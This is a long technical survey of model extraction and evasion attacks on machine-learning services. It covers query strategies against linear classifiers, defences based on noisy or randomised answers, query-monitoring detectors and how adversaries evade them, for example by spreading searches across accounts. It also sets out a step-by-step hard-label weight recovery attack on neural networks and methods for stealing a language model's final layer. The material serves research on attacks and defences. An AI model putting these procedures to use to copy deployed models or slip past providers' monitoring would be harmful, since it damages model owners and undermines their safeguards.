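In a longer study, published in a journal in 2012, the same group considered other measures of distance from m. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) prove in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that a convex flagged class can be very hard to evade with an input close to m when distance is measured in a straight line. The inputs within a given distance of m then form a round ball, which has no corners to test. The passing inputs may lie behind a small cap anywhere on the ball's surface, and each query tests only a small part of that surface.

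With 100 features, getting within a factor of two of the minimum cost takes at least 1.3 million queries in the worst case, and getting within 10% takes more than 10³⁷. The method based on 2d corners still works, but it only guarantees a cost within a factor of about √d of the minimum, or ten here. In the family of costs they studied, they have efficient methods at every accuracy, whichever class is convex, only for linear costs.

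This result doesn't protect linear classifiers. When changes are measured by straight-line distance, the smallest change that evades a linear classifier is perpendicular to its boundary, so an adversary with a rough estimate of w knows roughly which way to move.

### The line search as a copying method

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used Lowd and Meek's line search to copy linear classifiers, and it did poorly. The table shows the digits result given earlier and the results for two other datasets. The last column gives the calculated straight-line distance, relative to the minimum, that an adversary would have to move an input to evade the classifier if it followed the direction given by the inaccurate copy.

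| Dataset | Queries | Geometric error | Angle from w | Extra cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | 4° | 0.3% |
| Breast cancer | 940 | 0.162 | 9° | 1.3% |
| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | 39° | 28% |

The paper's text gives 970 queries for breast cancer instead of 940. Dimension coupling reached an error of 0.01 on these datasets with 31% to 60% as many queries.

One reason is that the line search takes longer when some weights are small. If a feature has a thousandth of the reference weight, the label doesn't change until about 1,000 units away, and the search needs ten doublings to reach that distance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the number of queries as d·log(1/(aε)), up to a constant, where a is the size of the smallest weight when w has length 1. If a is close to zero, the bound is much larger than d·log(1/ε).

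Small weights hardly matter for evasion. If all features are equally hard to change, a feature with a smaller weight than the reference can't be the best one to change, so Lowd and Meek's algorithm sets its weight to zero after a short test. In the example with weights 2, 3 and 6, it would estimate them as 0, 3 and 6. This estimate is 17 degrees off and would mislabel about 9% of uniform data, but it correctly identifies the third feature as the best one to change. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method wasn't designed to minimise geometric error.

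The last column of the table shows the same result for straight-line distance. If the estimate is at an angle θ to w, moving an input along the estimate until its label changes takes 1/cos θ times the minimum distance. On the digits data, the copy would be wrong on about 22% of uniform inputs, yet it would let the adversary evade the classifier by moving an input 28% farther than the minimum. A defence can therefore prevent anyone from making a close copy and still allow evasion.

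A strict limit on queries has the same weakness. An adversary who accepts a less than optimal change can use binary search along the line from m to the known passing input. In the three-feature example, five queries reduce the cost from 25 to 8.6, compared with a minimum of 6. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features, but the resulting cost may be many times the minimum if the passing input lies in a poor direction.

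## Noisy answers and other defences

The fast attacks on linear classifiers rely on truthful answers, so a provider can disrupt them by sometimes returning the wrong label. Honest customers get wrong labels too, so the defence is worthwhile only if it harms the adversary far more than the customers.

### Flipping answers at random

The simplest scheme flips each answer independently with a fixed probability ρ below one half. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this can't stop extraction. The adversary runs any query-synthesis learner designed for truthful answers, but sends each query r times and gives the learner the most frequent label. The probability that the majority is wrong is at most

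e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8).

If the learner makes q queries, then

r = 8·ln(q/δ) / (1−2ρ)²

brings this probability down to δ/q for each query. All q majorities are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner may itself fail with probability δ, so the whole attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

For q = 900, ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, r is about 1,960, and the attack takes about 1.8 million queries. At Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per prediction, that would have cost $176 instead of $0.09. The bound is loose, and a quarter as many queries are enough by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard sharper estimate.

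Under this scheme, 40% of the answers that honest customers receive are wrong. They can take majority votes too, but they need to send each query about 65 times to get the right label 95% of the time.

A provider could instead store its answers and repeat them, so that the adversary learns nothing new by sending the same query again. But the adversary can send x, 2x and 3x, which all have the same true label under a homogeneous classifier. If the provider ignores the length of the query, tiny changes in its direction work almost as well.

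### Binary search with unreliable answers

Voting is wasteful because the learner waits until it is almost sure of each answer before using it. A better method keeps a probability for every direction and lets weak evidence accumulate.

Suppose that, in one of dimension coupling's two-dimensional searches, every direction in the current range is equally likely. The learner queries the middle and gets a plus, which is correct with probability 0.6. It multiplies the probability of each direction that predicts plus by 0.6 and the probability of each other direction by 0.4, then rescales the total to 1. The half of the range that predicts plus now holds 60% of the probability, and the other half holds 40%. The learner makes its next query at the point that splits the probability evenly, rather than the angle. False answers shift probability away from the correct direction, but true answers outnumber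 them in the long run.

An answer that is correct 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits of information, so it takes about 34 of them to replace one truthful answer. Without noise, dimension coupling needs at most 1,134 queries for 64 features and a geometric error of 0.0001. Multiplying by 34 gives about 39,000 noisy queries.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured 36,546 queries, costing $3.65, for the digits data at ρ = 0.4. This is about 40 times the 900 queries needed without noise, although the noisy figure comes from dimension coupling and the noiseless one from the ellipsoid method. By the same calculation, the theoretical minimum rises from 840 queries to about 29,000, so even a better attack couldn't use far fewer queries.

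The method requires the value of ρ in advance. An adversary can estimate it by sending the same point 1,000 times and counting how often the less common answer appears, which usually gives ρ to within three percentage points.

When ρ is close to one half, the information in an answer is proportional to (1−2ρ)². The number of queries therefore grows as 1/(1−2ρ)², which is 25 for ρ = 0.4 and 2,500 for ρ = 0.49. The number still depends on the accuracy ε only through log(1/ε).

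### A perceptron for noisy streams

An adversary who has to choose queries from a stream of real inputs can't run these searches. The selective-sampling perceptron of Dasgupta and colleagues works on a stream, but it reflects its estimate v after every apparent mistake. A false label can make it reflect an estimate that classified the point correctly, which increases the angle between v and the true direction w. *Revisiting Perceptron* (Yan and Zhang, 2017) showed that a modified version can cope with such labels.

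The algorithm works in rounds, each of which halves an upper bound on the angle θ between v and w. Within a round, the learner queries only points x for which v·x lies between b/2 and b. A reflection moves v further when |v·x| is larger, so the upper limit b restricts how far a false label can move v. The lower limit ensures that updates from correct labels are large enough to be useful.

Suppose that 40% of the answers are false and that b is well below θ/√d, so v mislabels nearly half the points in the band. Out of 100 queried points, v mislabels about 50, and 30 of these get a true answer, which leads to a helpful correction. Of the 50 that v labels correctly, 20 get a false answer, which leads to a harmful correction. The two kinds of correction are about the same size, so the net gain is 10 helpful corrections, compared with 50 without noise. The learner also has to narrow the band as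 the noise increases, to keep v's right and wrong predictions balanced, and this makes each correction smaller.

These two effects each contribute a factor of 1/(1−2η), where η is the largest probability of a false label. Yan and Zhang prove that on uniform data the number of labels is

Õ(d·log(1/ε) / (1−2η)²),

and that no method can do much better. Previous efficient algorithms either tolerated only values of η up to about two in a million, or needed a number of labels that grew as a power of d with an exponent of order 1/(1−2η)⁴. For η = 0.4, that expression is 625.

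The narrower band also makes the learner wait longer for each query. The number of unlabelled points needed grows as d/((1−2η)³·ε), so flipping 40% of the answers multiplies it by 125. With 100 features and a target error of 0.1%, a shop that receives 1,000 card payments a day would need about 34 years to collect that many points, ignoring constants. Random flips therefore protect a model much better against an adversary who depends on real inputs than against one who can construct them.

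### Random, bounded and adversarial noise

So far, every answer has had the same chance of being false, which theorists call random classification noise. Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the chance may differ from point to point, in whatever pattern is worst for the learner, as long as it never exceeds some η below one half. Yan and Zhang's bound covers both kinds of noise.

The difference matters because some simple methods work only for random noise. One of them multiplies each labelled point by its label, plus or minus 1, and averages the results. Suppose w = (1, 0), the points are uniform on a circle, and the provider flips 40% of the labels where the two features have the same sign but none where they have opposite signs. The average then tends towards a direction 34 degrees from w. That direction has an error of 19%, and more labels don't reduce it. Zhang, Shen and Awasthi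 (2020), in *Efficient active learning of sparse halfspaces with arbitrary bounded noise*, note that minimising a single convex loss has the same weakness.

Zhang and colleagues extend the results for bounded noise to log-concave data. Their learner adjusts its estimate after every query, even when the label agrees with its prediction. For η = 0.4, it takes a step of 0.6 towards a label that contradicts the prediction and a step of 0.4 towards one that confirms it. Without the smaller step, the corrections can point the wrong way on average when the data are lopsided. The learner does use averaging to find a rough starting direction, since that direction only has to be better than a random guess.

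Their main concern is sparse classifiers, in which only s of the d weights differ from zero. With constructed queries, a learner can first work out which features matter and then apply dimension coupling to those alone. Zhang and colleagues give the number of queries for this combination as

Õ(s·(ln d + ln(1/ε)) / (1−2η)²).

With 10,000 features, 20 of which matter, an error of 0.1% and η = 0.4, this comes to about 8,000, ignoring constants. For a classifier that uses all 10,000 features, it comes to about 1.7 million. A provider that drops unhelpful features to simplify its model also makes the model much easier to copy.

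Adversarial noise may make the labels at some points wrong every time, but the share of wrong labels over the whole distribution is at most ν. Yan and Zhang's perceptron keeps its d·log(1/ε) label count if ν is below about ε/(ln(d/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)), and Balcan and Beyhaghi's strategic perceptron has the same tolerance. If ν is larger than ε, the label count can stop being logarithmic in 1/ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a lower bound of order d·ν²/ε² for some distributions. With 2% wrong labels and a permitted excess error of 0.1%, this is 400 labels per feature, compared with about 10 without noise.

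### Where the logarithmic rate is lost

Each halving of the angle θ requires answers about points closer to the boundary. If those answers are as reliable as the earlier ones, every halving takes the same number of labels, and the total grows as log(1/ε). If they become less reliable as θ shrinks, each halving takes more labels than the last.

Wang and Singh (2016), in *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition*, work out the effect. They assume that at an angle φ from the boundary, the probability of a plus label differs from one half by at least a constant times

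φ^(α/(1−α)),

where α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α allows the answers to be less reliable near the boundary. For every learner, including one that constructs its queries, they prove that some noise of this kind makes the number of labels grow at least as fast as

d·(1/θ)^(2α/(1−α)).

If α is 1/2, the gap between ρ and one half can shrink in proportion to φ. At an angle θ from the boundary, 1−2ρ is then proportional to θ, so the factor 1/(1−2ρ)² is proportional to 1/θ² and the learner needs about d/θ² labels. An angle of 0.001 radians takes about a million labels per feature, ignoring constants.

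Wang and Singh also give a margin-based algorithm that achieves the matching rate on a uniform stream without knowing α. So under this kind of noise, constructing queries gives an adversary little improvement in rate over filtering a stream.

| False answers | Labels needed, leaving out constants and smaller logarithms |
|---|---|
| None | d·log(1/ε) |
| Random or bounded, with probability at most η | d·log(1/ε)/(1−2η)² |
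| Adversarial, with a share well below ε | d·log(1/ε) |
| Adversarial, with a share ν above ε | at least d·ν²/ε² on some distributions |
| Reliability falling in proportion to the distance from the boundary | d/ε², for a geometric error of ε |

### A fresh classifier for every answer

The last row of the table suggests a better defence than uniform flipping. A provider could answer most queries truthfully and give unreliable answers only near the boundary, where active learners concentrate their queries and honest users send relatively few.

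*Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) proposed a defence in which the provider uses convex optimisation to learn a Gaussian distribution of good classifiers. For every query, the provider draws a new weight vector from the distribution and returns that classifier's label. All the classifiers give the same label to points far from the boundary, while a point very close to it is labelled plus about half the time.

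Suppose a model has 64 features, and the classifiers scatter evenly around w, typically 3.6 degrees away. On uniform data, honest customers get the wrong label for 3.6/180, or 2%, of their inputs. A typical input of length 1 lies 0.125 from the boundary and practically always gets the correct label. An adversary who wants a geometric error of 0.0001 has to ask about points roughly 0.0001 from the boundary, where the answer is correct only 50.5% of the time. The error rate ρ is then 0.495, so the adversary needs 1/(1−2ρ)², or about 10,000, noisy answers to replace each truthful one.

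Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that in the 2014 tests on 15 public datasets, active learners facing this defence typically ended up with a geometric error ten times larger than against a single fixed classifier, while customers lost little accuracy. In their own experiments, the points constructed by dimension coupling got the wrong label about half the time on average, and the query-synthesis attacks failed.

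Majority votes didn't help because some points got the wrong label more than half the time. This can happen if the distribution of classifiers isn't centred exactly on w. Most draws then mislabel the points between the boundary of w and that of the central classifier, so repeating the query makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

### Averaging random points

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that a much cruder attack defeats the randomised classifier. The adversary averages labelled points drawn uniformly from the sphere. Bounded noise can mislead this method, but here the noise is symmetric about w, so the components in other directions still cancel out and the average lies in the direction of w.

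With m random points, the angle between the average and w is about √(πd/(2m)). An adversary who wants an angle of ε therefore needs about

1.6·d/ε²

queries. For 13 features, the smallest number in the experiments, this gives about 2,000 queries for an error of 0.1 and 20 million for 0.001. The measurements were similar: at most 10⁴ queries for a geometric error of about 0.1 and about 10⁷ for 0.001, or $1 and $1,000 at Amazon's old price. The formal guarantee requires many more, because it contains a constant of about 2,200, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues say can be cut by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in practice.

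The adversary only needs to guess an upper limit on how widely the classifiers scatter. If the guess is far too low, the average is suspiciously short. The paper advises lowering the guess when this happens, but its proofs imply that the adversary should raise it.

The defence hardly affects this attack because very few random points fall where the answers are unreliable. In the example with 64 features, the noise increases the number of queries by 0.4%. To double the number of queries, the provider would have to scatter its classifiers about 45 degrees from w, and 25% of the labels honest customers receive would then be wrong. The randomised classifier removes the exponential saving from choosing queries, but it doesn't prevent learning.

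The remaining protection depends on the adversary's aim. Reaching a geometric error of 0.0001 with 64 features takes about 10 billion random queries, compared with 900 chosen queries without a defence. But an adversary who only wants a substitute that agrees with the model on 99% of uniform inputs needs about 100,000 random queries, which would have cost $10.

The adversary can also still save some queries by choosing its points, because drawing a new classifier each time reveals extra information. If the adversary sends the same point repeatedly, the share of plus answers shows how far that point is from the boundary, much like a confidence score. An adversary with a rough estimate of w could construct 63 points at right angles to the estimate and to one another, query each many times, and use the shares to correct the estimate. In the same example, this would take about 400,000 queries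 for a geometric error of 0.001, compared with 100 million for averaging. The calculation assumes an ideal Gaussian scatter and fresh randomness for every answer. The number of queries still grows as 1/ε² rather than logarithmically.

### Hiding which side of the boundary a query is on

Boundary differential privacy, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2019, also concentrates noise near the boundary. The provider defines a zone around the boundary, answers truthfully outside it and flips answers at a fixed rate inside it. The aim is for two answers from inside the zone to reveal almost nothing about whether the two queries lie on the same side of the boundary. A privacy parameter κ caps the odds either way at e^κ to 1.

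At a flipping rate of 0.4, two queries on the same side get matching answers 52% of the time, and two on opposite sides get them 48% of the time. The odds are 52 to 48, or 1.08 to 1, which corresponds to κ = 0.08. In general, the flipping rate ρ has to satisfy

(1−2ρ)² ≤ (e^κ − 1)/(e^κ + 1).

If 5% of customers' inputs fall in the zone, customers get 2% of their labels wrong, as with the randomised classifier above. The protection is much weaker, though, because the limit applies to a pair of answers and an adversary can combine thousands. Within the zone, the false answers are ordinary bounded noise at a rate of 0.4, so with fresh noise for each answer, dimension coupling still needs only about 37,000 queries for a geometric error of 0.0001. For each value of κ, the guarantee slows an adversary by a constant factor but doesn't change the logarithmic rate.

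Flipping a fair coin inside the zone doesn't solve the problem either. Answers would then be consistent outside the zone and random inside it, so an adversary could locate both edges by binary search, sending several nearly identical queries at each step. If the zone extends equally far on both sides of the boundary, the boundary is halfway between the edges. The randomised classifier avoids this weakness because its answers become unreliable gradually.

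### Watching the queries

Another defence is to answer truthfully but watch for customers who seem to be copying the model. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector that examines the distances between a customer's successive queries. It assumes that these distances are roughly normally distributed in ordinary use, and it raises an alarm when they aren't. Attacks of the time started with a few natural or random inputs and constructed many more from them, which distorted the distribution. Juuti and colleagues report that their detector caught all the extraction attacks published until then, with no false alarms.

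Binary search should be easy to detect in this way, because each query moves half as far as the one before. However, the detector judges each customer separately, so an adversary could run each of the 63 searches in the basic two-plane method from a different account. Each account would then send fewer than 20 queries, which is very little data for a statistical test. A stricter threshold would catch more of these accounts, but would also flag honest customers who adjust an input slightly to see how the prediction changes.

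Random queries are harder still to distinguish from normal use, because the distances between random points in many dimensions are close to normally distributed. The averaging attack therefore has a good chance of passing the test. *ES Attack* (2020) provides supporting evidence from experiments on neural networks, using an attack that generates its own images, starting from Gaussian noise. The detector flagged none of the first 300,000 images and, according to the paper, is also too slow for a commercial service.

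*D-ADD* (2025) reports a similar failure against attacks that send real images of the wrong kind, such as pictures of clothes sent to a digit classifier. It concludes that the detector suits attacks that mix real and artificial inputs, but not extraction in general. It also finds that defences that alter the confidence scores but not the top class offer almost no protection against label-only attacks, because an adversary can ignore the scores. Without the scores, an adversary copying a linear classifier needs about 14 times as many queries, as calculated earlier. Rounding the scores also does little to protect neural networks. In the *ES Attack* experiments, it reduced the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point on three datasets and raised it on the fourth.

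Better detectors might catch these particular attacks, but any detector has limits. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies defences that only observe queries. Karchmer proves that, for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence of this type can both let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone who tries to copy it. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is sufficiently hard. It uses attacks whose queries look random to the provider but contain a hidden structure that lets the adversary decode the answers.

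For linear classifiers, a simpler argument without cryptography leads to a similar conclusion. An adversary can draw queries at random from the same distribution as honest customers. No detector can then tell the two apart by their queries, and about d/ε truthful labels are enough to learn the classifier. With 64 features and an error of 0.1%, perfect detection of every other kind of query would raise the number of queries the adversary needs from about 640 to about 64,000, ignoring constant factors. To raise it further, the provider would have to limit how many predictions each customer can buy, which would also affect honest customers who make as many queries.

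## How far the result reaches beyond linear models

The extraction argument applies to any class of models, but the figure of d·log(1/ε) comes from the geometry of linear classifiers. For every other kind of model, someone has to find an efficient learner and then prove or measure how many labels it needs.

### When a change of features makes the model linear

Some curved boundaries become flat after a change of features. Take a model with a single input x that flags every value between two limits a and b. It flags x when

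x² − (a + b)·x + ab < 0,

which is a linear rule in the features x², x and 1. With three weights, d·log₂(1/ε) gives about 30 queries for an error of 0.001.

This estimate assumes the learner can query any point in feature space. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that every such query must correspond to a real input, an issue that Tramèr and colleagues had not addressed. In the example, no x gives x = 1 and x² = 3 at once, so the service can't label that combination. The adversary can query only points on the parabola (x, x²). Finding a short flagged interval can then take about 1/ε tries, as in Wang and Dughmi's example, even though the boundary is linear in feature space.

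Kernel machines apply a change of features implicitly. They give an input x the score

α₁·K(x, x₁) + … + αₙ·K(x, xₙ) + b,

where x₁ to xₙ are stored training examples and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. One common choice, the radial basis function kernel, corresponds to infinitely many features, so a bound proportional to d says nothing about it.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore tested an attack on these models that has no theorem to support it. The attack is uncertainty sampling with constructed points. At each step, the program generates random points, scores each with its current copy of the model, which takes no queries, and queries the deployed model on the point whose score is closest to zero.

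In adaptive retraining, Tramèr and colleagues also look for uncertain points, but they find them by line search against the service, so each step of the search requires a query. The table compares the two methods.

| Dataset | Queries, adaptive retraining | Accuracy | Queries, new method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
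| Adult (census records) | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this as a 5-fold to 224-fold improvement, although the Adult figures give a ratio of 227. On the other three datasets, the copy's error rate was roughly three and a half to five times as high. Adaptive retraining would presumably also have needed fewer queries to reach those higher error rates, so the ratios overstate the saving.

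Only the Adult result combines fewer queries with higher accuracy, and 48 queries is surprisingly few. Gaikwad's uncertainty-based attack on a linear model of similar census data still had an 18.5% error after 50 queries. The two models may have predicted different things. If one answer is much more common than the other, a copy can score well by giving that answer nearly every time, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't rule this out.

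### Decision trees

Decision trees classify an input by a sequence of tests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour that constructs its own queries and provably learns any tree with m nodes over n yes-or-no features. The number of queries is polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. By the extraction argument, the algorithm is also a guaranteed attack, but the number of queries can grow far faster than log(1/ε).

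The experiments used a different algorithm. It generates random inputs and is most likely to query those where a tree with the opposite answer would fit the earlier labels almost as well. On three of four datasets, it needed more queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues (on Adult, 244,188 compared with 18,323). But the older method had an advantage, because the replies it used identified which leaf of the tree each input had reached.

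On the fourth dataset, Steak, the label-only attack needed 1,334 queries instead of 5,205, but it did not produce a close copy of the original tree. The original classified 52.1% of the test inputs correctly and the copy 73.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of them.

### Copying a neural network with public data

Deep neural networks pass an input through several layers of simple units called neurons. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left the analysis of these networks as an open problem, because working out which networks a label rules out is very hard. The evidence on them therefore comes from experiments.

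Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, tested the attack that Gaikwad later used on census records. The adversary has no data from the target's field, so it chooses queries from a public pool. The pool contained 120,000 small pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, for image classifiers and 89,000 Wikipedia passages for text classifiers. The adversary labels a random starting set, trains a copy and uses it to predict labels for the rest of the pool. The adversary then queries the items it considers most useful, retrains the copy from scratch and repeats the process, usually for ten rounds.

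Pal and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which items to query. Uncertainty sampling picks items for which the copy's predicted probabilities are spread most evenly over the classes. A second strategy favours items whose predictions differ most from those of items already queried, which avoids near-duplicate queries. A third picks images that the copy would classify differently after a very small change, and a fourth combines the second and third.

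The table shows how often the copy and the target gave the same label on the target's test data. The target returned only labels, and the copy had the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as the target.

| Target | 30,000 random queries | 30,000 by uncertainty | 30,000 by the best strategy | Entire pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 76.8% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 85.0% |
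| Traffic signs | 83.8% | 85.5% | 86.7% | 93.7% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 82.4% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 79.2% | 82.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 84.2% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 90.1% |

Choosing the queries helped by less than four percentage points at this budget. Across all targets and five budgets, uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice in 7 of 30 comparisons.

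Error falls much more slowly than exponentially in these results. For the photographs, the combined strategy reduced disagreement from 38.5% after 10,000 queries to 21.6% after 30,000. If disagreement had kept falling by the same factor every 20,000 queries, it would have been about 1.6% by 120,000, but labelling the entire pool left it at 15%. Every strategy has the same labels once it has used the whole pool, so no choice of queries from that pool could have sustained the exponential rate. The likely cause is that labels for public pictures don't determine how the target treats its own kind of picture.

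Random inputs worked far worse. After 100,000 queries with noise images, the copy agreed with the photograph classifier on 10.6% of test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Pal and colleagues found that the targets rarely assigned noise to some classes, so the copies couldn't learn to recognise those classes. A linear classifier with a large offset causes the same difficulty.

Confidence scores helped here too. With 10,000 queries, they raised agreement from 64% to 77% for photographs and from 73% to 87% for traffic signs. Reaching these levels with labels alone took 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Knowing the exact architecture mattered less. When the copy of an image classifier had more or fewer layers than the target, agreement changed by about eight percentage points at most.

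### Recovering weights from the shape of the boundary

A copy made in this way imitates the target's answers but may have entirely different weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that aims to recover the weights themselves from labels. It applies to networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. Its decision boundary therefore consists of flat pieces and bends only where a neuron switches.

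A tiny network might output plus when x₂ is greater than max(0, x₁ − 1). Its decision boundary runs along the horizontal axis as far as (1, 0) and then rises at 45 degrees. An adversary who sees only labels can trace this boundary, find the bend and conclude that a neuron switches there.

The full attack works as follows:

1. Take two inputs with different labels and find a boundary point between them by binary search.
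2. Measure the tilt of the boundary with more binary searches nearby, then move along the flat piece until it bends.
3. Measure the tilt beyond the bend. Together, the two tilts show in which directions the bend extends.
4. Collect many bends and group those that lie on a common hyperplane, which normally belong to the same first-layer neuron. The hyperplane gives that neuron's weights up to scale and sign.
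5. Determine the sign, which tells on which side of the hyperplane the neuron is active.
6. Use the recovered layer to compute the inputs to the next one, and repeat.

Binary search is as efficient here as it is against a linear classifier. But the adversary also has to find enough bends for every neuron, and the linear theorem does not bound the number of queries that takes.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated their method on an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. The best earlier label-only attack had handled at most four neurons. However, the demonstration was not a complete attack from outside, because the team assumed they already had the earlier layers exactly when recovering each layer, and calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's formula instead of measuring it with queries. They also left out the time needed to group the bends. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic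 Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made this grouping step several orders of magnitude faster, which reduces computation but not the number of labels needed.

Carlini and colleagues argue that the number of queries grows only polynomially with network size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that this depends on every neuron switching between active and inactive often enough for the adversary to observe it. In trained networks they found neurons that stayed active on every input they tried, and observing such a neuron switch became exponentially harder with depth. An adversary who ignores these neurons gets the later layers wrong. Ito and colleagues instead infer their effect from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy gives the same answers as the original as long as those neurons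 stay active, although its weights may differ.

In September 2026 the same team published *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, which reports what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. It improves step 5. The boundary's tilt depends on a neuron's weights only on the side where the neuron is active, so the adversary can find the sign by comparing tilts it has already measured. In a test with 50 bends per neuron and exact data, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons. The earlier method got 337 right and would also have needed more queries.

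The complete attack succeeded on four small networks, each with 784 inputs and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. It recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of Gaussian random inputs. The paper doesn't report agreement on real images, where some of the missing neurons might be active more often.

The attack took about 5.3 billion queries for each four-layer network and 106 billion for each six-layer one. At Amazon's old price, those queries would cost about $530,000 and $10.6 million. Nearly all of them were used to collect bends. Each bend took roughly 265,000 queries, partly because the adversary has to measure the tilt separately along each of the 784 inputs.

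The four-layer networks have about 13,500 parameters, and the attack recovered the weights to a precision of about 0.00001. If we treat each parameter as a feature of a linear classifier, d·log₂(1/ε) gives around 225,000 queries. The attack used more than 20,000 times as many. This shows how far the best complete attack is from the linear rate, but it doesn't show that the attack is inefficient, because the formula hasn't been proved to apply to networks.

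### Language models

The last step of a large language model is also linear. The model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. There may be 50,000 scores, but they depend on only h numbers, so all lists of scores lie in an h-dimensional space. An adversary who collects slightly more than h lists of scores can find h and recover the matrix up to an unknown linear change of coordinates.

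Another 2024 paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. The method is closer to solving equations than to active learning from labels. It requires numerical scores, or a setting that lets customers shift the scores and so measure them indirectly. A service that returns only text provides neither. Even with the scores, the method doesn't recover the earlier layers.

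Developers have reported copying on a much larger scale. Anthropic, for example, attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to competing laboratories. If the attribution is right, commercial developers are willing to make millions of queries to copy a model. But we can't tell from the total how error falls as queries increase. Testing for a d·log(1/ε) rate would require measuring the copy's error at several query counts, with the same target and error measure.

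The linear formula isn't useful here, even as a rough guide. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and an error of 0.001, it gives about a trillion labels, roughly 60,000 times the number of exchanges Anthropic reported. Those exchanges returned whole passages of text, which can carry far more information than a one-bit label. The laboratories also had their own language models to start from and could benefit from Claude's answers without reproducing its weights.
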